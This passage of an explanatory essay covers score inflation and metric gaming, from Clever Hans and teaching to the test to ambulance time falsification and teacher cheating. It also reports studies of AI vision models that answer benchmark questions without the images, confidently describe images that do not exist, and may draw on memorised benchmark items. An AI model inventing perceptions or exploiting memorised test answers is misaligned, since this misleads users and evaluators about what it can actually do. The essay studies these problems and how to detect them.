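Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to calculate this for three benchmarks. MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) have five options per question. MMMU-Pro (university subjects) has four in the version they used. The table compares two generations of Google's Gemini.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Accuracy kept | Kept above chance |
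|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Every model in the table beat chance without the images, so the questions contain usable clues. But on all three benchmarks, the newer Gemini scored lower than the older one without images and higher with them. Asadi and colleagues write that in every case they tested, a model's accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. That isn't true of Gemini 3 Pro on the two scientific benchmarks according to these counts, which come from a later step in the same study. Newer models have since replaced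 all four, so the percentages describe an earlier generation.

Asadi and colleagues trained a much smaller, text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions that the benchmark's makers had never published, the model beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The small model had a big advantage because it had studied 100,000 questions from the same source as the test. It could learn, for example, which findings the question writers tended to use as wrong answers. We therefore can't infer much from its win about how the radiologists or the large models reached their scores. But the win does show that a candidate can beat a radiologist's score on this benchmark without seeing a single X-ray, so the score alone can't establish that a model reads X-rays well.

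### Answering as if the image were there

The students in the SAT experiments could see that the passages were missing, but Asadi and colleagues mostly didn't tell the models that anything was wrong. They sent the usual question and the instruction to base the answer on the image, but left the image out. Many models described an image anyway, which the researchers call a "mirage". In a separate test of 200 questions with no images, the models confidently described invented details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave the number plate of a car in a photograph that didn't exist.

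The researchers compared this with what they call guessing mode, in which the instructions tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored lower in guessing mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from what the question states when it is told to guess, but also draws on subtler patterns in how people write such questions when it isn't told that the image is missing.

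That explanation is plausible but unproven. The comparison covered only one model, and when the model was told to guess, it was also told to write down its reasons, which could have affected its answers. Benchmark designers often look for leaky questions by asking a model to guess without the image, and whatever the cause, this will miss some of them. MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the rest without images.

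In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that mirages have two causes. A model may answer directly from clues in the text, or it may build a false internal picture and answer from that. They examined the internal activity of two openly available models given real images. For each image, they paired two of the model's answers. One closely matched the answer it gave without the image. The other answered a reworded question that the model had declined to answer without the image. A simple classifier could tell the two apart 71% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. It did best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few written clues.

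Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to later work. If they are right, rewriting the questions will remove only the first kind. But their labels are a rule of thumb, since a model may give the same answer with and without an image either because it ignored the image or because the image confirmed the most likely answer.

### Filtering the questions

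Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model in a comparison first answers the benchmark without images. The researchers then discard every question that at least one model got right, and compare the models on the rest with the images restored. The filter removed about three quarters of the questions on each of the three benchmarks.

Many of those questions may have been good. If three models each choose at random among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so the filter would remove about half of a benchmark that contained no clues. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, so clues and luck both explain a large share of the removals.

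The filter also makes the remaining scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% that blind guessing would give. This doesn't mean that it interprets images worse than a guesser, because the filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on those questions.

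Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. The evidence for even that use is weak. Filtering changed the order of the models on two benchmarks, and both times only second and third place swapped. After filtering, those places were 2.0 points apart on one benchmark (514 questions) and 1.1 points apart on the other (428 questions), differences small enough to be due to chance.

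### Removing what the ability needs

An examiner can check whether a score depends on the target ability by removing the information that ability needs and seeing whether the score falls. Hans was tested this way without a question, students without a passage and models without an image. The check takes little effort and works even when nobody knows what the clues are. Before Pfungst had noticed any head movements, he could already show that Hans wasn't doing sums.

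The score candidates get with the information removed sets a new baseline for the test, and a normal score at or below it is no evidence of the ability. But that score doesn't show that candidates who had the information ignored it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8% on MedXpertQA-MM with images and 37.9% without, so the images must have changed its answer from wrong to right on at least 39.9% of the questions. The model may have used them on many more, including some it could have answered without them, just as a student who could have guessed an answer may still have found it by reading the passage.

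Candidates can also score points from memory if they have seen the test items before. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy when it answered without the images, which suggests that the model relied partly on knowledge of that benchmark.

A score that drops to chance doesn't prove that the questions contain no clues, because another candidate may find some that the first one missed. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when given no warning, and the small X-ray model found patterns only after studying thousands of examples. The baseline therefore depends on the candidate's instructions and training, and the highest baseline is the one that matters.

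The clue also has to be removed completely. Before Pfungst got large blinders, von Osten supplied smaller ones that Hans could peer around. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner. By that count, Hans was right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, which would be strong evidence that he didn't need visual signals.

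A fall in score when information is removed shows that the candidate used that information, but not how. Hans's score collapsed when he couldn't see, but that would also happen to a horse that read the numerals. In 49 trials of Pfungst's main experiment, Hans could see the card clearly but the questioner didn't know the numeral on it. A horse that could read wouldn't need the questioner to know the numeral, yet Hans got only about four of these trials right.

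## Preparing for one particular test

Pupils who prepare for a test usually learn some of the subject, but their scores can still mislead, because the test covers only part of the subject and people use it to judge the whole. If teachers can predict which part will be tested, an hour spent on that part raises scores more than an hour spent on the rest. The result is score inflation, in which test scores rise more than the ability they are meant to measure.

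### Twenty topics out of a hundred

Suppose a subject has 100 topics and the exam always has one question on each of the same 20. A student who learns only those 20 will score 100% while knowing a fifth of the subject. A student who doesn't know which topics come up will score 20% on average by learning 20 at random, and would have to learn all 100 to be sure of full marks.

Most classes start with some knowledge. Suppose one class already knows 40 of the 100 topics, including 8 of the 20 in the exam, and its teacher spends the year on the other 12 exam topics. The table compares the exam with an audit test, a second test of the same ability that candidates had no reason to prepare for. The audit test here draws 20 topics at random from all 100.

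| | Exam | Audit test, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 40% |
| After learning the 12 missing exam topics | 100% | 52% |
| The same, but forgetting 15 topics outside the exam | 100% | 37% |

In the second row, the class has learned 12 topics but its exam score has risen by 60 points, so 48 of those points are inflation. In the third row, the teacher made time for the exam topics by dropping revision of everything else. The class now knows less than it did at the start, but its exam score is still perfect.

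If an exam always covers the same fraction f of a subject, learning one of the topics it covers raises the score 1/f times as much as it raises knowledge of the subject, or five times as much here. Drawing the topics at random each year would remove this advantage, because every topic would then add the same amount to the expected score.

### A district that changed tests

Nobody can count the topics that a real class knows, so researchers look for inflation by giving a second test. Koretz, Linn and colleagues did this for *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991) in a large, poor, urban American school district, which they agreed not to name. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, until spring 1986, then switched to a similar commercial test, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third-grade pupils (aged about eight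 or nine) in 36 schools.

The scores are grade equivalents, which give the school year and month when a score would be average. Pupils took the tests in the spring of third grade, when the national average was 3.7. The table shows the median school.

| | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

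The district's own mathematics scores dropped when the test changed, then recovered by about six months. Koretz and colleagues attribute the drop to an unfamiliar test and a more recent, tougher national comparison group. On the old test, though, the third-graders of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986.

Test C's national norms were also seven years older than Test B's. When the researchers converted the 1990 scores to newer norms, the median on Test C fell to 3.7. The schools were therefore about six months ahead of the national average on the test they were using, but exactly average on the one they had dropped.

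The gap varied greatly between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Only five did better on Test C, by about three months at most. The gap also appears among the roughly 750 pupils who took both tests in 1990. Their median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

A change in the pupils probably doesn't explain these differences, since the share of minority pupils in the typical school moved by less than two percentage points between 1986 and 1990. To check whether teachers had instead stopped teaching material that Test C covers, the researchers wrote another test that matched the content of Test B and the district's curriculum. It used different kinds of question, including open-ended ones and multiple-choice ones with more than one right answer. Because such questions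 are harder, the researchers calibrated the test on pupils in two other districts. The district's pupils still did worse on it than on Test B, by seven months in mathematics and three in reading, which a change in what the district taught can't easily explain.

The reading results are less clear. Scores on Test C fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, as in mathematics, but scores on Test B hardly rose. By 1990 the median school did about equally well on the two tests once the researchers had adjusted the norms. One explanation is that preparing for Test C had raised the 1986 score, that this boost then disappeared, and that preparing for Test B never helped much. But the comparison can't rule out that the pupils of 1990 were simply worse readers.

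### Whether the pupils were trying

The researchers' tests didn't count for anything, so the pupils might not have tried hard on them. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kinds, a few weeks after the official test. If pupils tried less hard on the researchers' tests, they should have done worse on the parallel form too.

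| Median percentile | Official Test B | Parallel form | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78 | 78 | 136 |
| Reading | 57 | 55 | 133 |
| Vocabulary | 61 | 63 | 136 |

The scores barely differed. Koretz and colleagues acknowledge that recent practice on the official test could have hidden a loss of effort. But the gap between Tests B and C in mathematics was 16 percentile points, so if lost effort had caused it, practice would have had to add almost exactly that much in a few weeks to hide the loss. The group was small and abler than the district as a whole, which makes the check less precise, but low motivation is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

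In an interview for Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991), Daniel Koretz said the only possible explanation was that teachers had tailored their lessons to the test. The paper infers this from the scores and doesn't describe any lessons. Koretz also doubted that better tests would solve the problem, because teaching to a test can push scores above what pupils' knowledge justifies even when the test covers worthwhile material. Replacing multiple-choice questions with a few long practical tasks might even make the problem worse, since performance on one such task is a poor guide to performance on another.

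### Chicago's two tests

Chicago provides a larger test of the same idea. From 1996–97, pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a year. Those who failed went to summer school and retook the test. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national average in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs.

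*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared the scores with those predicted from earlier trends and the pupils' backgrounds. By 2000, scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 in reading. Scores in other large mid-western cities stayed roughly level over the same years.

Chicago pupils also took a state test, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, which didn't affect promotion or probation. Chicago had been catching up with other poor urban districts in Illinois on this test since 1993. Third- and sixth-graders didn't catch up any faster after the new policy began, but eighth-graders caught up somewhat faster from 1996, mostly in reading. After allowing for earlier trends, Jacob estimates that the policy had a slightly negative effect on state test scores.

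The state test was an imperfect audit. It may have been the test that mattered most to schools before 1995, because newspapers used it to compare schools and the city paid little attention to the Iowa test. Some of the earlier rise in its scores could also have been inflation. It also puts more weight on problem-solving, so gains in basic skills would show up less. But its scores kept rising in absolute terms, so the example above, in which the class forgets 15 topics, may be too pessimistic for Chicago.

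Jacob next looked at which questions pupils had improved on. One version of the Iowa test was used in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so he could compare results on identical questions. In 1998, the share of correct answers was 3.9 percentage points higher on questions about calculation and number concepts, but only 1.7 points higher on estimation, data interpretation and word problems. Pupils improved by 5.7 points on calculations with fractions, but made little or no progress on word problems with several steps. The Iowa test puts heavy emphasis on calculation, so the gains were largest where preparation would raise scores most, though the smaller gains elsewhere suggest that some of the learning was broader.

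In reading, pupils improved about equally on every kind of question, but they improved more on questions near the end of the test than on those near the start. They gained 3.6 points on the first fifth and 6.7 on the last fifth. Jacob thinks this is because pupils who used to give up before the end now kept going. They also left fewer questions blank, but even if they guessed at random on all the extra questions they answered, that would account for only 10% to 15% of the gains.

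Extra effort on a test raises a pupil's score without raising ability, so by definition it inflates the score. But it differs from narrow teaching, because a pupil who used to give up halfway had a score that was too low. The higher score may be more accurate, though it would be a mistake to treat the increase as learning.

### Preparation or poor security

Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development, thinks that lax security inflates scores whatever the stakes, and that researchers have been wrong to blame high stakes. In 1987 a West Virginia doctor, John Cannell, discovered that every American state was reporting above-average scores on national elementary-school tests. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) points out that nearly all of those tests carried no official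 rewards or penalties. Schools often ran the tests themselves, and teachers could read the questions beforehand and reuse the same version for years.

Phelps objects that nobody can repeat the 1991 study, because the researchers never named the district or the tests. He also complains that they presented it as preliminary and never explained what was at stake, saying only that people perceived the testing programme as high-stakes. He asks why anyone would expect two independently written tests to agree, or a district to teach the same mathematics in 1990 as in 1986. He finds the parallel-form result suspicious too, because pupils should have tried harder and scored better on the official test if it really had high stakes.

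The secrecy is a serious weakness. But his last point can be answered, because eight-year-olds may not notice pressure that their teachers feel. The official stakes also matter less than he suggests. A teacher who expects the local newspaper to print the results has a reason to prepare pupils for that test, even if bad results can't get anyone sacked. Cannell's findings support the view that scores can become inflated without formal stakes.

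Results on the parallel form are also evidence against lax security as the main cause of the gap in that district. If teachers had drilled pupils on the actual questions or altered their answer sheets, scores should have fallen when the researchers used different questions, but they stayed the same. The gains on Test B carried over to new questions of the same kinds but not to Test C, which fits preparation for the style and content of Test B much better than advance knowledge of its questions.

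Fewer of Phelps's objections apply to the Chicago evidence. The city, the tests and the penalties are all public. Chicago never used the same version of the Iowa test two years running. It did reuse versions later, so a teacher could have kept old copies, but memorised answers would have helped with word problems as much as with fractions, and the gains in mathematics were uneven. A separate study by Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that cheating, although it had increased, explained only an extremely small part of the gains. The objection that the two tests covered different things still applies, since the state test required more problem-solving.

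Phelps tried to test the rival explanations using Cannell's data. He estimated each state's inflation by how far its scores exceeded what its results on a separate national assessment would suggest. States with tight security averaged 8.9 points of inflation and states with lax security 10.6. In an analysis of 20 states that also included general achievement, rotation of questions and the presence of high-stakes tests, neither security nor rotation had a statistically significant effect. High-stakes testing went with less inflation, but that result was also too uncertain to rely on. Phelps says the analysis is a poor test of the security explanation, because states that ran several tests could choose which one's security to describe. It is also a poor test of the preparation explanation, because a state counted as high-stakes if it had any high-stakes test, even when the inflated scores came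 from a different test.

Phelps's best evidence against preparation comes from coaching for the SAT. A 1990 review of 21 comparisons found average gains of 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal part and 0.16 in mathematics, much less than coaching companies advertised. Phelps also quotes a researcher who concluded that the time needed for much larger gains "rapidly approaches that of full-time schooling". That is a good reason not to pay for a short course, but schools do have that much time with their pupils, and Chicago's schools had it for years.

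Phelps and Koretz disagree more fundamentally about whether tests sample a subject. Phelps argues in *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, his review of Koretz's book *The Testing Charade*, that most state tests don't. States publish standards, which list what pupils should learn, and the test developers he worked with wrote at least one question for every standard. If the standards make up the whole subject, teaching everything on the test is teaching the subject.

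But a single standard can cover many different questions. Koretz's book mentions a woman who noticed that her state's test always used regular polygons, whose sides and angles are all equal. Even if a test like that included a question on polygons every year, as the standard requires, pupils could get full marks without ever having seen an irregular polygon. Phelps replies that good question writers aren't so predictable and that states should hire better ones.

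Phelps and Koretz agree on this point more than their tone suggests. Phelps says that if outsiders administer a test securely and the questions change enough, teachers can't teach to its details because they don't know them. His example is Chile's university admission test, which he says has never shown inflation. Koretz's explanation also implies that an unpredictable test would be hard to inflate. They differ over how much has to change. If new questions keep testing the same standard in the same way, teachers can still prepare students for the pattern, even if the wording stays secret.

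### Familiar and unfamiliar questions in one test

Koretz told Education Week that officials could watch for score inflation by following a second test that nobody teaches to, such as the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks achievement across the United States. If scores rise sharply on the high-stakes test but not on the second one, officials should be worried.

Critics can always reply that the second test covers different material. The Nonpartisan Education Review, which published both of Phelps's pieces, makes this objection to a comparison between Texas's state test and the Stanford, a commercial test. The Stanford is proprietary, so the researchers couldn't compare the two tests' content directly and relied on an earlier study of a different grade and an older Texas test. In that study, the standards the two tests shared accounted for only 61% of the questions.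 A gap between scores on two such tests could reflect preparation, different content or both.

Putting the audit inside the official test avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose that 10 of the 20 exam topics come up every year and the other 10 are drawn at random from the remaining 90. The class that knows 40 topics starts out knowing 4 of the regular topics and 36 of the other 90. If it then learns the other six regular topics, it will get 100% on the regular questions and still average 40% on the rest. Its overall score rises from 40% to 70%, though it knows only 46 topics. The inflation shows up as a 60-point gap between the two halves, which all the pupils took on the same day with the same motivation.

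Audit questions might be harder than ordinary ones, so examiners need to know how pupils who haven't prepared do on each kind. They also have to keep changing the audit questions, or teachers will start preparing pupils for those as well. In the first three trials of this design, on mathematics tests in three grades, the audit questions worked as intended in many of the comparisons. The gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was associated with factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation. The trials probably understated score inflation, because several features of their design made it harder to detect.

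### Benchmark questions in the training data

Scores on AI benchmarks can become inflated in the same way. Researchers often publish a benchmark's questions and answers online, and companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet. A model may therefore have been trained on the test questions and answers, even if nobody at the company intended that. It is like a pupil whose teacher kept last year's paper, except that a model can retain far more old papers.

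Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share e of the public questions, and would get a share a of unseen questions right. Its score on the public benchmark is

e + (1 − e)a

and the gap between that and its score on new questions is e(1 − a). The table shows the effect of memorising 20% of the questions.

| Score on unseen questions | Score on the public benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 14 points |
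| 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| 95% | 96% | 1 point |

A small gap can therefore mean that the model saw few of the questions, or that it is good enough not to need the memorised answers. In the second case, the model had seen the questions but this had little effect on its score, so a user who only wants to know how well it does on new questions can mostly ignore the exposure.

A company can look for exposure by searching its training data for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. This misses reworded or translated questions, and outsiders usually can't do it because they don't have the data. Outsiders can instead give a model the first half of a question and see whether it produces the second half word for word. If they can see the probabilities that the model assigns to text, they can also check whether it gives the benchmark's questions a higher probability in their published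 order than in random shuffles. If the published order is arbitrary and the model has never seen it, the chance that it is more probable than all of 99 shuffles is 1 in 100, because any of the 100 orders is equally likely to come first.

These methods can show that a model has seen a benchmark, but not how much its score benefited. To measure that, researchers need an audit test made of new questions of the same difficulty, and difficulty is hard to match. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, the models' scores fell but their ranking didn't change. If some models had become more fitted to the old pictures than others, the ranking should have changed. This suggests that much of the drop came from harder pictures, though it would also fit a boost that all the models shared. A model whose training ended before the benchmark came out can serve as a control, as the two other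 districts did in 1991. If its score drops as far as the other models' scores on the new questions, those questions are probably harder.

New questions can still produce inflated scores if they follow the same pattern as old ones. The small text-only model that outscored radiologists on chest X-ray questions couldn't have memorised the answers, because the questions were unpublished. But it had learned from earlier questions what such questions and their answers usually look like.

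## Meeting targets by changing what is counted

Exam candidates can usually change only their own answers, but people at work often produce the records their managers judge them by. They can therefore raise a score by changing which cases count, when timing starts or what is written on the form. In the 1970s an economist and a psychologist separately described what happens to a measure once people's success depends on it.

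### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s many central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. That amount can be measured in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls telling a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists his 1975 paper as the first to mention the law.

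Goodhart meant his law as a joke and had only a little evidence for it, so he was surprised when others took it seriously. Many now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original is about the link between a quantity that officials try to control and another that they care about. A central bank can hit its money target exactly and still lose control of inflation, without anyone falsifying a figure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which pursuing a metric can go wrong, and gaming is only one of them.

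The American psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that the more heavily governments rely on a statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was police forces under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Officers could corrupt the statistic by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. They also distorted the justice system itself by offering burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and some burglars probably confessed to crimes they hadn't committed.

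Campbell also noted that people in Chicago distrusted the vote counts in elections but trusted the census, even though elaborate precautions protected the votes and hardly any protected the census. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while little had depended on the census until recently.

### Paying for what can be measured

A target can also do harm when every figure is honest, by drawing effort away from work that nobody measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) derives this effect, already a familiar complaint, from a mathematical model. Earlier models usually gave the worker a single task, so a bigger bonus simply led to more work on it. In this model the worker has several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure.

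One of their examples is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how carefully he works. The model makes three assumptions:

- An hour of work costs the builder the same effort whichever task he spends it on.
- A job done without any care is worth nothing to the owner, however quickly the builder finishes.
- The builder will put in a certain number of hours without a bonus, because people don't dislike all work.

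Suppose the owner offers a bonus for speed. An hour spent on speed is no harder for the builder than an hour spent on care, and it earns him more, so he spends every hour on speed and the owner gets a worthless job. Without the bonus, the builder works his usual hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so the owner can ask for a sensible mixture. Among the contracts in the model, a flat fee is therefore best. Earlier models had explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of risky pay, but this result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

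The conclusion is extreme because it rests on extreme assumptions. If working carefully also made it easier to work fast, a bonus for speed would encourage both. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a teacher's bonus for basic skills, which exams can measure, should be larger if teaching those skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, and smaller if the two compete for the teacher's time, as they do when teachers teach to the test. They also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a steadier wage.

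### Real work and gaming in the same score

In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom add that a worker may be able to manipulate the measure, and that the employer should then weaken the bonus to limit the effort wasted on this. A small model can show how such manipulation affects the work and the ranking of workers.

Let the score be a + g, where a is real work and g is gaming. The employer can't tell them apart and pays b for each point. Real work costs the worker a²/(2s) and gaming costs g²/(2k), so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The worker chooses a and g to maximise

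b(a + g) − a²/(2s) − g²/(2k)

A little more real work earns b and costs a/s per unit, so the worker adds more until a = sb. By the same reasoning, g = kb. Workers with a high s are good at the job, and those with a high k find gaming easy, perhaps because they have fewer scruples.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ability at real work, s | 2 | 1 |
| Ease of gaming, k | 0.5 | 3 |
| Real work | 2b | b |
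| Gaming | 0.5b | 3b |
| Score | 2.5b | 4b |

Ben scores 60% more than Ann but does half as much real work. Changing the pay rate, b, can't correct the ranking, because b multiplies everything in the table equally. (Investors had the same problem when they tried to use fees to screen out unskilled fund managers.) But a higher b does make both of them do more real work, so a target can improve a service and still rank the people providing it in the wrong order.

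If a unit of real work is worth 1 to the employer and gaming is worth nothing, the total benefit after both kinds of cost is

sb − (s + k)b²/2

which is greatest when b = s/(s + k). That is 0.8 for Ann and 0.25 for Ben. If gaming were impossible, the best rate for both would be 1, the full value of the work.

Gaming changes the ranking only when some people find it much easier than others. If Ann and Ben had the same k, gaming would raise both scores by the same amount and Ann would still come first. An audit that made gaming six times as hard for everyone would also put her ahead, with about 2.1b to Ben's 1.5b. The model assumes that gaming takes no time away from real work. If the two competed for the same hours, as speed and care do for the builder, Ben's real work would fall as well.

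### Ambulances in under eight minutes

In 1996 the British government decided that English ambulance services should reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes by 2001. Most services missed the deadline. In 2002 the target became part of an annual "star rating" for each service. A service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time got no stars. Newspapers published the ratings, and chief executives of services with no stars could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, counted how many of the roughly 31 services met the 75% target.

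| | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A calls | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| Less urgent calls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The star ratings included no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and services hardly improved on those calls. That fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, though the call categories were meant to give dying patients priority anyway.

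The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the health service, discovered that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. It reanalysed the records of every English ambulance service and found signs of the same practice in about a third of the services.

Staff also had less visible ways to improve the figures. Each service decided for itself what counted as category A. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the proportion of calls in that category ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. Employees at many services alleged that colleagues chose or changed a call's category according to how fast an ambulance could get there, but the inspectors found hard evidence only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service contacted fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the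 31 services had recorded times inaccurately. Some hadn't started the clock as soon as the call came in, and some had changed a call's category after the ambulance arrived.

### Reading a spike at a threshold

The inspectors found the altered times by looking at how many calls had each response time. Response times depend on distance, traffic and the number of free ambulances. None of these factors changes suddenly at eight minutes, so the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. In some services, it instead jumped just before eight minutes and dropped sharply afterwards.

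To check that a jump wasn't due to chance, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls at each time from 7:01 to 8:00 and extended it to predict the number from 8:01 to 9:00. In most of the services where they judged the break significant, the actual number was outside the range where it would be expected to fall 95% of the time. But the altered calls are in the minute used to fit the line, which makes the prediction too high. The method is therefore better at showing that calls are missing than at counting them. To count them, an analyst should fit the line to times further from the threshold.

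The table shows an invented service with 10,000 category A calls. In the third column, staff have altered the recorded times of 400 late responses. In the fourth, they have altered no records but have started the clock a minute late on every call.

| Recorded time | True times | 400 times altered | Clock a minute late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5:00 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 5,300 |
| 5:01–6:00 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
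| 6:01–7:00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 7:01–8:00 | 900 | 1,300 | 800 |
| 8:01–9:00 | 800 | 400 | 700 |
| Over 9:00 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Within eight minutes | 72% | 76% | 80% |

With the altered times, there are 400 more calls than expected just before the threshold and 400 fewer than expected just after it. This match is good evidence that late calls were recorded as on time. It also puts the size of the effect at four percentage points, although nobody can tell which 400 of the 1,300 calls were really late.

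A spike can have an innocent cause. One service had spikes at every whole minute, including eight, because its staff had rounded many of the times they recorded to the nearest minute. Rounding makes the figures less accurate, but it isn't gaming. An analyst can check for it by looking for spikes at minutes that have no target.

Even a spike that appears only at the target doesn't prove that anyone falsified a record. English hospitals had a target of four hours for dealing with patients in emergency departments, and the distribution of waits peaked at four hours. If a patient would otherwise wait 4 hours 20 minutes, staff can actually admit or discharge them after 3 hours 55 minutes. The record is then true, and whether the patient benefited depends on whether the hurried decision was good. Ambulance crews are less able to do this because they can't easily save a minute at the end of a journey.

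The absence of a spike is even less informative. Starting the clock late raises the invented service's result by eight points, twice as much as altering the times, and the number of calls still declines smoothly. A service whose ambulances really were a minute faster would produce the same column. To tell a late clock from faster ambulances, an auditor needs a separate record, such as the telephone exchange's log of when each call came in.

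### Altered answer sheets

A test answer sheet has more clues than a single response time. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) used these clues to look for Chicago teachers who had changed their pupils' answers on the Iowa test. They had every answer from pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000, and looked for classes with two unusual features.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of possible cheating by teachers. The first was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a very small rise, or a fall, the next year. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers. For example, a teacher in a hurry may fill in the same block of answers on many sheets, or a pupil may get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can occur by chance or have an honest explanation, so they counted the classes that had both.

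Suppose there are 10,000 classes. Among those with normal answers, 5% have the rise and relapse, and among those without the rise and relapse, 5% have suspicious answers. If the two features were unrelated, about 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25 classes would have both. If 225 classes have both, about 200 need another explanation. Jacob and Levitt's calculation also allows for some natural connection between the features, which they estimated from classes with less unusual answers.

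Jacob and Levitt found about 200 cheating classes a year, or 4% to 5% of their sample. This is probably an underestimate, because some cheating classes have only one of the features, and the method doesn't detect a teacher who gives pupils extra time. When they altered answers themselves to test the method, it missed many of the moderate cases.

The estimate assumes that honest classes wouldn't have both large gains and suspicious answers so often. The strongest support for this is that pupils in classes with both lost most of their gains the next year, while pupils in classes with equally large gains but normal answers kept most of theirs, as they should if they had learned something. When the researchers assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random, the method found little cheating.

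Cheating also depended on incentives. After Chicago attached penalties to the test in 1996, cheating rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils but not in others. It was less common in classrooms where two grades took different tests, which made altering the answers more work.

*Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?* (Apperson, Bueno and Sass, 2016) studies an unnamed American city where officials had looked for classes with far more answers erased and changed from wrong to right than the state average. In 2009, more than half of the city's elementary and middle schools were in the most worrying category. The state sent monitors to the next year's tests, and the number of such classes fell steeply.

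Counting erasures can't detect a teacher who gives pupils the answer before they write anything. In the first two grades, teachers read the questions aloud and could hint at the right option with their tone of voice. Apperson and colleagues subtracted the wrong-to-right changes from each pupil's total to estimate how many answers had been right at first. Once the monitors arrived, this number fell sharply in the first two grades but changed little in grades three to five, where pupils read the questions themselves.

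The false scores harmed the pupils, who later did worse than expected in reading and English. The gap was at least as large as the one between having a first-year teacher and having one with five years' experience. Apperson and colleagues think this was partly because pupils with inflated scores no longer qualified for extra help.

### Wells Fargo and Volkswagen

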